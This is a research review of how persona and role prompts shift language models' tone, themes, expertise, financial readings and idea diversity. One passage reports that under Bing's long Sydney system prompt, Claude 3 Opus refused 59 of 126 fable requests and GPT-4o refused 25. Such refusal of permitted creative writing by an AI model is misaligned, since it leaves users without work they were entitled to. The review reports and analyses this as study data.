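GPT-4 identified extraversion with 97% accuracy, much better than people did. However, it was poor at judging the quality of stories. It gave GPT-4's stories 4.84 out of 5 for likeability, while human readers gave them 3.74, and it always gave them 5 for cohesiveness.

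Newer work suggests that the one-sentence prompt partly limited the earlier results. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) started from the questionnaire results of 290 real people. One model turned each person's results into a character description of about 1,000 words. A second model answered a life-story interview in that character, producing around 8,000 words, and a third estimated the person's traits from the interview alone. The estimates correlated with the person's real scores at 0.75 on average. For comparison, when people retake a similar questionnaire about two weeks later, their two sets of scores correlate at about 0.89.

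In the same study, characters high in emotionality (roughly, how anxious and sentimental a person is) told slightly more negative stories (correlation −0.23). Their stories also swung more between positive and negative from one part of the interview to the next, and this link was stronger (0.30). So a role can change how much the tone varies as well as its average, and an average tone score would mostly miss the variation. The character descriptions covered typical emotional patterns, so the instructions may have prompted some of this variation. All ratings of the stories' content came from language models.

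Negative emotion also seems unusually easy to elicit. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, with or without an assigned trait. A judge model rated the personality that came across. Asking for neuroticism explained about 93% of the variation in how neurotic the speaker seemed, whatever the role. Asking for openness explained only about 25% of the variation in how open the speaker seemed, while the role explained 42%. Even when no trait was requested, the salesperson role made the model seem more conscientious and less open.

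Two judge models agreed closely on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) and much less on agreeableness (0.50), so negative emotion is also easier to score. But the prompts described each trait with a list of adjectives, and the judges may partly have been recognising those adjectives. The experiment tested high neuroticism but not low neuroticism, which is the cheerful direction.

### Experts who sound more expert

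Expert roles are useful here because researchers can compare an answer's tone with its correctness, which is less subjective. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, law, finance, science and technology. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced it.

| Quality | No role | One-line expert role | Detailed role picked for the question |
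|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The averages in the bottom row are almost identical, but answers under the detailed roles had more depth and less clarity. They were much longer, with more caveats and technical terms. This suited requests for advice, where the detailed roles scored slightly higher, but not requests for an explanation, where having no role scored best.

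The extra caution seems to have come from the wording of the detailed roles, because answers scored slightly lower on safety with a bare "You are an expert economist" than with no role at all. Xiao and colleagues also requested much of the added depth in the detailed roles, which they wrote to encourage professional terminology and specialist framing. Judges may also mistake length for expertise.

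The accuracy row records only a judge's opinion. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, a judge preferred the writing and role-play produced with expert personas, partly for their better tone and format, but coding scores fell. One model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a maths expert's persona.

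Some of these effects may have little to do with expertise. In models trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, nearly every persona improved scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text in the prompt. A placebo like the passage about ocean currents in *The Quine Test* would be a good test of that explanation. Both studies used small or older models, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller in current ones. The gain in apparent depth seems more robust, since Ji and colleagues found it in most of the eight models they tested.

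A role can make a text sound as if a certain kind of person wrote it without adding the knowledge that such a person would have. For example, text written in the role of a cynical writer could sound worldly without being any better informed about how factories close.

### Warm words and cold advice

A role doesn't have to mention emotion to change the tone. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an advice forum about problems with partners, relatives, friends and colleagues. Eight models answered them in English, both without a role and with one such as "You are a native Korean speaker." In a third version, the models received and answered the questions in Korean, then translated their answers into English. The study covered twelve languages besides English.

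The experiment aimed mainly to compare the persona with real use of the language. Comparing the persona with no role is more useful for measuring the effect of a role, because the prompts were otherwise the same. The first three rows below show the change from the answers with no role, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Native-speaker persona | Answer written in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone (LIWC) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
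| Attention to feelings and relationships (judge) | −0.59 | −0.38 |
| Practical guidance (judge) | −0.98 | −0.54 |
| Chose confrontation (34.1% with no role) | 32.3% | 28.8% |

The persona made the advice warmer according to the LIWC word list, but less attentive to people's feelings and much less useful according to the judge's ratings. One example shows how the two measures can differ. Asked about unequal incomes in a relationship, the model answering in Dutch opened with the tension, insecurity and conflict that money can cause, and its answer scored 1 out of 100 for tone on LIWC. The answer from the "native Dutch speaker" recommended open communication and a shared budget, and scored 55. The judge rated the first answer as more attentive. Its tone score was probably low because it named the problem.

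No human readers checked these results, but a second judge model, tested on a subset, found the same direction as the first for every difference in style between the persona and translated answers. Some of the guidance might also have been lost because the answers were shorter. Even so, a researcher who had used only LIWC would have reported that the persona made the advice kinder.

The last row of the table comes from a separate task, in which the model had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct route such as mediation. Won and Hu stress that the persona chose confrontation more often than the models did when working in the language itself. Compared with no role, though, the persona shifted the average choice by less than two percentage points, even though it clearly changed the style of the advice.

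The researchers also tested two longer versions of the persona on 100 questions and two models, adding either "who grew up using that language" or "who currently uses that language". Neither phrase adds much information, since native speakers usually do both. With all three versions, the answers gave less practical guidance than answers written in the language. But the drops in emotional expressiveness and attention to feelings were weaker with "currently uses", and only some versions produced significant differences in helpful or hostile wording. The tone results therefore depended more on the persona's wording than the guidance results did, which is a reason to test any hopeful or cynical role in several wordings.

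### Gloomy events or gloomy wording

These experiments leave little doubt that a short instruction can shift a text's valence, especially towards negative emotion. They mostly can't show whether the shift comes from themes or from wording.

Keeman's material shows that events alone can change a score. Each emotional story has a neutral version with the same characters and objects and about the same length. In the neutral version of the college-fund story, the brother has stolen nothing and the balance has grown by four percent. Neither version names an emotion, yet VADER scored the two sets of stories differently, so a lower score is weak evidence of gloomier prose.

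The experiments that most clearly separate wording from themes have little to do with stories. Sahler and Jentzsch, for example, asked a model to name the capital of France in a tone of disgust, which left it almost no choice of themes. Wigler and colleagues gave their models far more freedom and found 37 links between personality traits and the topics of the life stories. But the character descriptions also contained facts from the real people's lives, which could account for some of those topics.

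An experiment could separate the effects of theme and wording by having each writer produce a plot and then having both writers turn both plots into stories. If the cynical writer's version of the hopeful plot still scored as hopeful, the score would depend mostly on theme rather than wording. A bitter score would point to the wording instead.

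## Experiments that measure which subjects and facts the text covers

A more direct way to find out whether a role changes themes is to measure what the texts are about.

### Telling a new theme from a reworded one

In the slowest method, coding, readers answer a fixed list of questions about each text, such as who causes the conflict, how it ends and what the moral is. A topic model automates part of this by finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, such as "factory", "shift" and "union", and estimating how much of each text belongs to each group. Because it ignores word order, it could show that both writers wrote about a factory closure but not that the town recovered in only one story.

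Most of the experiments below use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, but it also responds to wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of two people who both suggested eating plenty of fruit but worded it differently, and whose ideas scored only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both included sensors, tracking and an app. The score doesn't determine whether the kettlebell and the rope count as one idea or two, because that depends on how finely one divides ideas.

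One solution is to remove the wording before comparing. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, had GPT-5.4 reduce each story to a one-sentence synopsis of its protagonist, situation, conflict and outcome, then compared the synopses. Their main score is a ratio:

ρ = (1 − average similarity of the model's texts) / (1 − average similarity of people's texts)

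A model whose stories vary as much as people's stories gets a ρ of 1. With no role, three models scored between 0.37 and 0.49 on the full stories and between 0.51 and 0.59 on the synopses. So most of the sameness was in the plots, and the rest was in the prose. The same test can show whether a role changes a story's theme or only its wording, by checking whether stories written under two different roles still differ as synopses. But a synopsis drops minor characters and recurring images, so the test can miss some changes of theme.

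Embeddings are more trustworthy for comparing large sets of texts than for comparing two texts. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked three people to sort batches of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same idea. Across ten batches, the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.92 with an embedding-based diversity score and 0.39 with a count of distinct word pairs. This was a fairly easy test because the batches differed widely, from fewer than two groups on average to more than eight.

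### Fables under the name of Sydney

Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, famous for its apparent sincerity and unusual relationship with people. Microsoft changed the product within weeks, but Sydney's conversations and articles about them entered the training data of later models. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) used this history to compare a long role instruction with a very short one. They ran 12 models with no system prompt, with the original Bing prompt and its many rules, or with the line "You are Sydney".

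Every request was for a very long fairy tale about two animals, and the tale had to have a hidden meaning. There were 21 pairs of animals and six topics, including the model's own situation, the coexistence of humans and AI, and the ideal relationship between two humans. One request for each combination makes 12 × 3 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 texts.

The bare line is a useful test because, unlike the hopeful and cynical roles, it names no themes, so any change in subject must come from what the model has learned about the name "Sydney". However, the model could associate the name with the city instead of the chatbot, and semantic leakage could then lead it to place the turtle in an Australian harbour.

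Milička and Bednářová published the fables as a resource for other researchers and haven't counted themes or morals by persona. They report that fables written under the long prompt tended to end with an explanation of their hidden message, which makes the moral more explicit but doesn't show that the moral itself was different. When a story included an octopus, it tended to represent the AI and was sometimes named Loom. Other stories also often used weaving as a metaphor for AI. Milička and Bednářová present these motifs as similarities across models and personas, so the motifs are not evidence that the role changed the subject.

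The long prompt had clearer effects on length and refusals. Every model wrote shorter texts under it. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fable anyway. Under this prompt, all the models had problems with stories about their own situation. A later study of themes would have to account for the missing stories, because ignoring them would make the long prompt's fables seem less concerned with the model itself.

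The one-line role may also affect style. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, and so does a fable that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when given only that line. The turtle admits "I'm confused. I'm afraid", and the hedgehog answers with a matching list of weaknesses. But this is a single passage, and Milička and Bednářová don't report how often the model writes this way with no system prompt.

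It is therefore still unknown whether the short role changed the themes as much as the long one. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the long prompt combines a character with rules about introductions, secrecy and suggested replies. Much of the question could be answered with the published fables. They form 1,512 sets of three, minus refusals, and within each set only the system prompt differs, while the model, topic and animals stay the same. Comparing one-sentence synopses within each set would show whether "You are Sydney" changes the plot in the same direction as the full prompt.

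### What an investor role finds and how it reads it

It is easier to identify what a role leaves out when models work from company reports than when they write fiction, because a fiction writer can invent any facts. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies. The models read each report as a neutral analyst and in nine investor roles. The short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, is the role closest to a cynical writer, with instructions to probe for hidden liabilities and downside risk. The long-only investor is the closest to a hopeful writer, with instructions to lean toward "upside drivers and durable strengths".

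The reports were too long to use whole, so the researchers cut them into passages of about 400 tokens. A search program fetched the eight passages whose embeddings best matched a query. In one arm of the experiment, each role had its own query. In the other, all the roles read the same eight passages, fetched once with a neutral query.

From these passages, the model produced a score between −1 (bad news for the company) and +1 (good news). The system prompt required this neutral score to be independent of the role, and the model could express the role's own view in a separate score. If a role affected the neutral score only through the passages it received, the effect would disappear when every role received the same passages. Any remaining effect comes from how the model reads them.

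This table shows changes relative to the neutral analyst, averaged over the twelve models. The neutral analyst's search took 13.9% of its passages from the section on risks.

| Role | Passages from the risk section | Change in score, role's own search | Change in score, neutral search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller | 20.9% | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Risk manager | 22.3% | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Environmental and governance investor | 19.8% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
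| Long-only investor | 13.5% | +0.11 | +0.05 |

Asaad and colleagues report that, for these four roles, an average of 69% of the effect remained when the passages were identical, with individual models ranging from 44% to 89%. The pessimistic role, the short seller, kept most of its effect. The optimistic role, the long-only investor, had a smaller effect to begin with and lost about half of it. So the pessimistic role worked mainly by changing how the models interpreted the evidence, while the optimistic role depended more on being given favourable passages. The effects also varied widely between models, as the short seller role changed one model's score by 0.74 and another's by almost nothing.

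Two roles' searches typically returned about six of the same eight passages (a Jaccard overlap of 0.66). Giving every role the same passages reduced the average gap between the most positive and most negative role from 0.59 to 0.44.

The choice of passages had more influence on which facts the model discussed, while the role had more influence on its verdict. The researchers compared the explanations that one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave for its neutral scores with the neutral analyst's explanations for the same reports. The median similarity was 0.72 when roles had their own searches and 0.81 when they shared passages. It rose only to 0.85 when the model stayed a neutral analyst and the prompt described the investor's outlook as the user's. Moving the outlook from the model to the user changed the scores more than sharing passages did. For example, it reduced the short seller's effect by a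 median of 73%.

The short seller's explanation for the chip maker AMD covered restrictive debt and a possible write-down after a merger when it was based on passages from the role's own search. With the neutral passages, the same role discussed a 93% rise in revenue, and the score differed by 0.50. For Coca-Cola, both roles read the same eight passages, which mentioned $15.4 billion in cash and similar assets and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion. The long-only investor based its recommendation to buy on the cash, while the short seller based its recommendation to sell on the tax dispute.

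The Coca-Cola scores were 0.50 apart when both roles used identical passages and 1.20 apart when each role had its own search. Asaad and colleagues attribute most of the 1.20 gap to interpretation, but by their figures interpretation accounts for only 42% of it. They chose this report because it had the largest gap of all 3,575 reports, so almost any second measurement would probably have shown a smaller gap.

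A search program, not the models, chose the passages by matching the text of a query, and a query about hidden liabilities will naturally find passages about liabilities. The story-planning test had a similar phrase-matching problem. The experiment therefore shows little about which files a model would open if it could search for itself. It also didn't test a neutral analyst reading the passages found for a short seller. The remaining 31% therefore measures how much the search adds when the reader already has the role, and the effect of the same passages on a neutral reader may be different.

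Role effects also depend on how open the material is to interpretation. In smaller tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 with fixed evidence, the typical effect was 0.14 for company reports and 0.11 for medical trials, but only 0.02 for government reports and 0.01 for court opinions. These tests used different roles, such as a patient advocate and a trial lawyer, so the comparison is rough. Fiction is presumably more open to interpretation than any of these documents.

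### Whether many roles widen the range of ideas

When many people ask a language model for ideas, they tend to get similar ones. Some researchers have tried to fix this by giving the model a different role for each request and pooling the results. Their experiments also test whether roles change the ideas or only the wording, because a hundred roles that changed only the wording would produce no more ideas than one.

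Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, created ten detailed personas that differed in culture, thinking style and interests. GPT-4o wrote 30 three-sentence plots for each persona, all about adventures on other planets. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 100, plots by the same persona averaged 87.4 and plots by different personas averaged 82.9. Thirty plots from a generic prompt scored 91.0.

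GPT-4, a different model, wrote the generic plots in 30 separate requests, while each persona's plots came from a single request for a list. A model writing a list can see its earlier plots and avoid repeating them, so the gap between 91.0 and 87.4 may have little to do with personas. The gap between 87.4 and 82.9 is better evidence, although plots from one list may resemble each other for other reasons. The most distinctive persona, Carlos from the Caribbean, did change the subject, with plots about inflatable balloon animals and a hotel drifting into space, but his description included a passion for comedy.

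Azad and Baten used 32 personality profiles, one for each combination of high and low scores on the Big Five traits, and kept the model the same. The table shows ρ without a role and then with the mixture of profiles.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.45 → 0.72 |
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
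| Smartphone slogans | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.66 → 0.93 |

Diversity rose in eight of the nine cases, though it never reached the human level of 1. For stories, the prompt told the model to let the personality influence tone, voice, imagery and pacing, and the researchers measured the gain only on full texts, so some of the gain is probably in style. Applying their existing method for comparing synopses to the persona stories would show how much of the gain was in the plots.

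Nguyen and colleagues come closer to separating ideas from wording, because their measure agreed with people's groupings, at least for hypotheses. They compared one model without personas to a mixture of five models with personas such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington. They isolated the effect of the personas by looking only at texts involving the model used in both conditions. The figures below are the gains from personas, as a percentage of the diversity of people working alone.

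| Who did what | Scientific hypotheses | Very short stories |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote everything | +23.8 | +31.1 |
| AI drafted, person edited | +7.6 | +8.8 |
| Person gave ideas, AI wrote | +5.5 | +7.2 |
| Person drafted, AI edited | +1.8 | +7.2 |
| AI gave ideas, person wrote | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Personas made a large difference when people copied the AI's text and almost none when people wrote the final version themselves. The smaller figures are uncertain because each is probably based on about ten texts per task from the shared model. The pattern still makes sense, since what people write themselves already varies from person to person.

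This result complicates the interpretation of the second half of Wan and Kalman's study, in which 97 people wrote short stories, some with the option of seeing the personas' plots. Other researchers had found that AI plot ideas made people's stories more alike. Wan and Kalman found no such effect, and one of their analyses suggested that seeing a single plot made the stories more varied (p = 0.019), though a more cautious analysis did not (p = 0.103). They credit the diverse personas with preventing the sameness, but the personas may not have been the reason. The study had no group that saw plots written without personas, and in Nguyen and colleagues' study, people who used a single model's ideas without personas produced writing about as varied as that of people working alone.

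Pooling many roles usually widened the range of text a model produced in these studies, but the size of the effect varied, probably in part because the studies used different sets of roles. Personality profiles did not make GPT-5.4's lists of unusual uses for objects any more diverse. On the same kind of task, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, raised the diversity of Gemma 4's answers by 78.8% over having no role. They searched for personas whose descriptions were as far apart as possible in embedding space, whereas personality profiles share most of their wording and differ in a few adjectives. They also found that personas chosen to represent a population well were closer together than a random set, so a realistic sample of writers is not necessarily the best source of varied plots.

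Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest ten fitness products per session, one after another, and sorted the ideas by category to avoid the problems with embeddings. Personas of ordinary people made separate sessions more different from each other but made the ideas within each session more alike. The researchers attribute this similarity to the persona staying in the model's input and influencing every new idea. Adding an instruction to draft short titles first, then revise them to be more distinct, countered this effect, and the persona and instruction together produced more varied ideas than people did. Someone who asks a model in the role of a cynical writer for ten plots in one conversation may therefore get a narrower set than the default assistant would offer, even if those plots would add variety to a collection from many writer roles.

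## Comparisons between models and between stages of training

When researchers compare a role with no role, the result depends on the model's default character as much as on the role. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a model's stories end happily under a hopeful role, 30% under a cynical role and 70% with no role. The hopeful role adds 20 percentage points and the cynical role removes 40. A second model might have the same percentages under both roles but write happy endings only 40% of the time with no role. Its hopeful role would add 50 points and its cynical role would remove 10. A researcher who compared each role only with the default would think the first model responded more strongly to the cynical role and the second to the hopeful one, although the gap between the two roles is 60 points in both models.

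Post-training shapes a model's default character, so it helps to compare a base model with its post-trained version. The two share an architecture and initial training, unlike models from different companies. Lu and colleagues used such pairs to study where the default character comes from. They identified a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models that corresponds to the assistant, then pushed the base versions' activity in that direction. When these base models completed sentences about their own purpose and traits, they tended to write as helpful kinds of people. It therefore seems that the default character comes mainly from human characters that a base model can already write, and that the idea of being an AI comes later.

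It is hard to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version because the base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. It may treat "You are a cynical writer" as the first line of a text to be continued. Researchers therefore have to give the two versions different input or leave out the role instruction.

### How training changes stories written without a role

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut human short stories off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the text and had four versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write the rest without role instructions. The first version was the base model, and each later version added a stage of training: imitating sample answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then learning from pairs of a better and a worse answer (DPO), then learning from rewards for answers that can be checked automatically.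 Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker* and 330 from writing workshops and a public website.

A classifier then labelled the main emotion of each sentence. These are the approximate shares for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Emotion | Human ending | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

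OLMo's base version was 27 points above the human level on conflict, and its trained version was about 12 points below it. Li and colleagues say that training left the model further from human writing than before, but their figures don't show this for conflict or surprise. They also compared base and trained versions of three other models, and the combined share of conflict and surprise fell with training in all three. On the *New Yorker* stories, the trained versions of those models were between 33% and 39%, fairly close to the human 41%, whereas OLMo fell to about 20%. Training therefore seems to reduce conflict and surprise generally, but OLMo may be an extreme case.

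Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training. This may matter for pessimistic roles, because a mournful writer needs sadness, while a cynical writer who exposes corruption needs conflict, which training reduced. The cynical role might therefore have to shift the model further from its usual writing. Nobody has tested this by giving these four versions a role.

To measure themes, Li and colleagues turned each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance from one sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. This ratio is high when a story stays with one subject for a while and then jumps to another, and low when it moves in even steps. It was 0.105 for people, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 for the last two versions. The trained model's average step was slightly longer than the human one,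 so its lower ratio reflects more even movement rather than slower movement. The ratio doesn't show which themes a story contains, so stories with opposite endings could have the same score.

Training also made the continuations more alike. The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as human style did, while the trained model's varied about half as much as human style. In the human texts, the share of conflict and surprise differed by 17.8 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the three sources. In the trained model's continuations, the gap was only 3.3 points. The model was given at least 40% of each story, but its continuations still moved towards its usual tone. A role is an explicit instruction to write differently, which may work better than an example the model has to imitate without being told to.

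An earlier paper, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), found a similar pattern in style. A base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, performed best overall. An instruction-trained version of GPT-3.5 failed on some texts, which all had nearly the same position on two of the style scales.

The step from the base model to SFT is the least certain part of the OLMo results, because the base model received only the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. The study also didn't test whether readers found the trained model's stories flat.

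### Models that keep telling the same story

Writing a new story gives a model more freedom than continuing someone else's. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had ten models write new stories from 44 prompts on a Reddit writing forum, where people had already posted stories of 200 to 300 words. In each comparison, a judge picked which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story.

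People judged 100 of these comparisons. When a model had written the reference, they picked a different model's story over a person's 91% of the time. When a person had written the reference, they still picked a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 comparisons.

In a larger test, the researchers had GPT-5 reduce each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, then compared embeddings of these summaries. When a person wrote the reference story, the candidate by another person was closer to it only 30.8% of the time. For nearly all of the larger models, a second story by the same model was closer 80 to 90% of the time.

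A person's story is more like a model's than like another person's, possibly because models write something near the average human plot, while each person departs from it in a different direction. The model's story would then usually be the nearer one, just as the center of a circle is closer to most points on the edge than those points are to one another. This would make a model's default story a fairly central starting point, from which a role could move it in many directions.

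Thennal D K and Hatzel's study provides less evidence about training than about models in general. They compared three post-trained versions of a small OLMo model, and the SFT version repeated itself least, at 62.6%. They left out the base model because its stories were incoherent and ignored the word limit, so the results can't show how post-training as a whole affects plots. They conclude that both scale and post-training reduce diversity, but their larger models differ from the small ones in much more than size.

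They also tried to make the stories more varied. Telling models to write something as different as possible from all the earlier stories reduced repetition, but the models' stories were still much closer to each other than to people's stories. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, helped the SFT version but did little for the two later ones. They didn't try roles, which give a model more direction than an instruction to be different and had widened the range of plots in most of the persona experiments.

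### Whether the default assistant is an optimist

With no opinionated role, models tend to plan happy turns and to answer personal questions joyfully. That doesn't establish that they expect good things to happen. A benchmark released in July 2026 tested 16 models on this by asking each question in two ways. In one scenario, a clothing shop is deciding whether to sell online. The model estimates the probability that the online channel becomes profitable and, separately, the probability that it doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100, and the score measures how far they depart from that:

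score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The benchmark subtracts the number a model gives for failure from the number it gives for success, so a model that gives success 60 and failure 50 scores +10, which counts as optimistic. The 60 scenarios covered subjects such as exams, business and exercise habits. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive average scores. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). All the models scored about zero on control questions that stated the odds.

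The researchers also compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Of the other two pairs, one score fell and one rose. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the post-training recipe, although the study can't show which part of the recipe is responsible.

The score is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a model gets a positive score by giving high numbers to whichever outcome the question mentions. This isn't optimism in the ordinary sense. An optimist who answers 80 and 20 and a pessimist who answers 20 and 80 both score zero. The benchmark's published averages for six models, from a smaller pilot, can be used to separate optimism from a general habit of answering high or low. The last column below averages P(success) and 100 − P(failure), which cancels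 out that habit.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Benchmark score | Balanced estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47% |

The benchmark classes Haiku as an optimist and Sonnet as a pessimist, but their balanced estimates are the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also classed as an optimist, has the lowest balanced estimate. The scenarios have no known correct answers, so these estimates can't show whether a model is too hopeful. They suggest that the models differ less in hopefulness than the benchmark's scores imply. The "optimism" that training added or removed may largely be a readiness to agree with the question.

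The same problem affects a test that seems very relevant to role instructions. The researchers added a warning to the system prompt that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told the model to correct for this. The warning removed only part of GPT-5.4's lean. But a model that followed it would lower P(success) and raise P(failure), and those changes cancel out in the score. If P(success) fell from 60 to 50 and P(failure) rose from 50 to 60, the score would stay at +10. The test is therefore weak evidence of how far a system prompt can shift a model's expectations.

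The warning also differs from a pessimistic role because it told the model to be accurate and not to default to pessimistic estimates either. A cynical role gives the model a character who expects the worst. Researchers could test whether such a role changes the odds the model gives by asking the same paired questions under hopeful and cynical roles and comparing the balanced estimates.

Changing the facts had a larger effect. Adding one sentence of encouraging or discouraging context moved estimates by 20 points or more in total. For a startup, the encouraging fact was that it had kept several customers through multiple contracts, and the discouraging one was that expenses were rising almost as fast as revenue. These facts are evidence, so a sensible forecaster would change the estimate too. The result gives a useful scale for judging roles, because a cynical role that moved the odds by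 20 points would have about as much influence as a new fact about the case. Describing the person in the scenario as a stranger, a close friend or "you" changed the score by less than two points.

### Villains and gloomy writers

In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023), 17 trained writers produced 30 stories with GPT-3.5. The writers complained of moralistic, predictable endings and said the model had trouble with darker topics. If newer models have the same trouble, a pessimistic role might change a story less than the role's wording suggests.

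The closest large test, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is about villains. It used 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt described each model as an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene to continue. Other language models listed the places where the performance didn't fit the character and rated how serious each mismatch was.

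| Kind of character | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

As the characters became less moral, scores fell from 3.19 to 2.60 when the prompt said "You are playing the role of" the character, and from 3.13 to 2.61 when it said "You are the character". The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models' difficulties began with characters who were selfish but not outright evil.

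The scoring formula makes the size of the drop a little uncertain. Each score starts at 5, loses points for inconsistencies and gains 0.15 for every turn the character speaks, so a villain with fewer lines would score lower than a hero with the same inconsistencies. The average penalty was also only modestly higher for negative traits (3.41) than for positive ones (3.16).

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because the most heavily penalised villain traits included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, which developers train assistants to avoid. This is plausible, but they did not test base models for comparison. The differences between companies are weak evidence at best, because their models differ in many ways besides safety training. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 2.96 on villains, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48.

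There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to a writer who is merely gloomy. A pessimist can be honest and kind, and Yi and colleagues attribute the problem more to deceit and hypocrisy than to negativity in general. Some of the villains that models played best were openly nasty, such as Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, whose listed traits include being violent and irritable. A sarcastic, disillusioned narrator is probably closer to that type than to a schemer.

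A cynical writer's characters could be harder for models to write. In one scene from tests by Yi and colleagues, a manipulative fairy queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. If that habit carries over to ordinary stories, a model could give the factory story a bitter voice but still write a corrupt mayor who shouts at people, rather than one who quietly moves the money, as a cynic would expect. This remains a guess, because the tests covered models from 2025 playing single characters, not current models writing whole stories.

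### Whether one measurement predicts another

Even a well-measured role effect may not hold for other models or other wordings. Hu and colleagues compared six models and found that expert personas had a larger effect on those with more training in following system prompts. These models improved more on tasks where a persona helped and got worse by more on tasks where it did harm.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, examined this in more detail. They tested seven pairs of base and trained models with 57 personal attributes, including age, risk tolerance and "life attitude", which is probably the closest to hopeful or cynical. Each prompt described a person in one sentence and asked for a choice between A and B. The effect of an attribute is the change in the log odds of A when only that attribute changes:

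effect = log(P(A) / P(B)) with one value − log(P(A) / P(B)) with the other

If a cautious persona picks A 40% of the time and a bold one 60%, the log odds go from −0.41 to +0.41, an effect of about 0.81. Both versions of each model were given four worked examples and answered in the same format, which avoids much of the difficulty of getting a base model to follow instructions.

After training, the average effect ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair. Training also changed the effects of some attributes more than others. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

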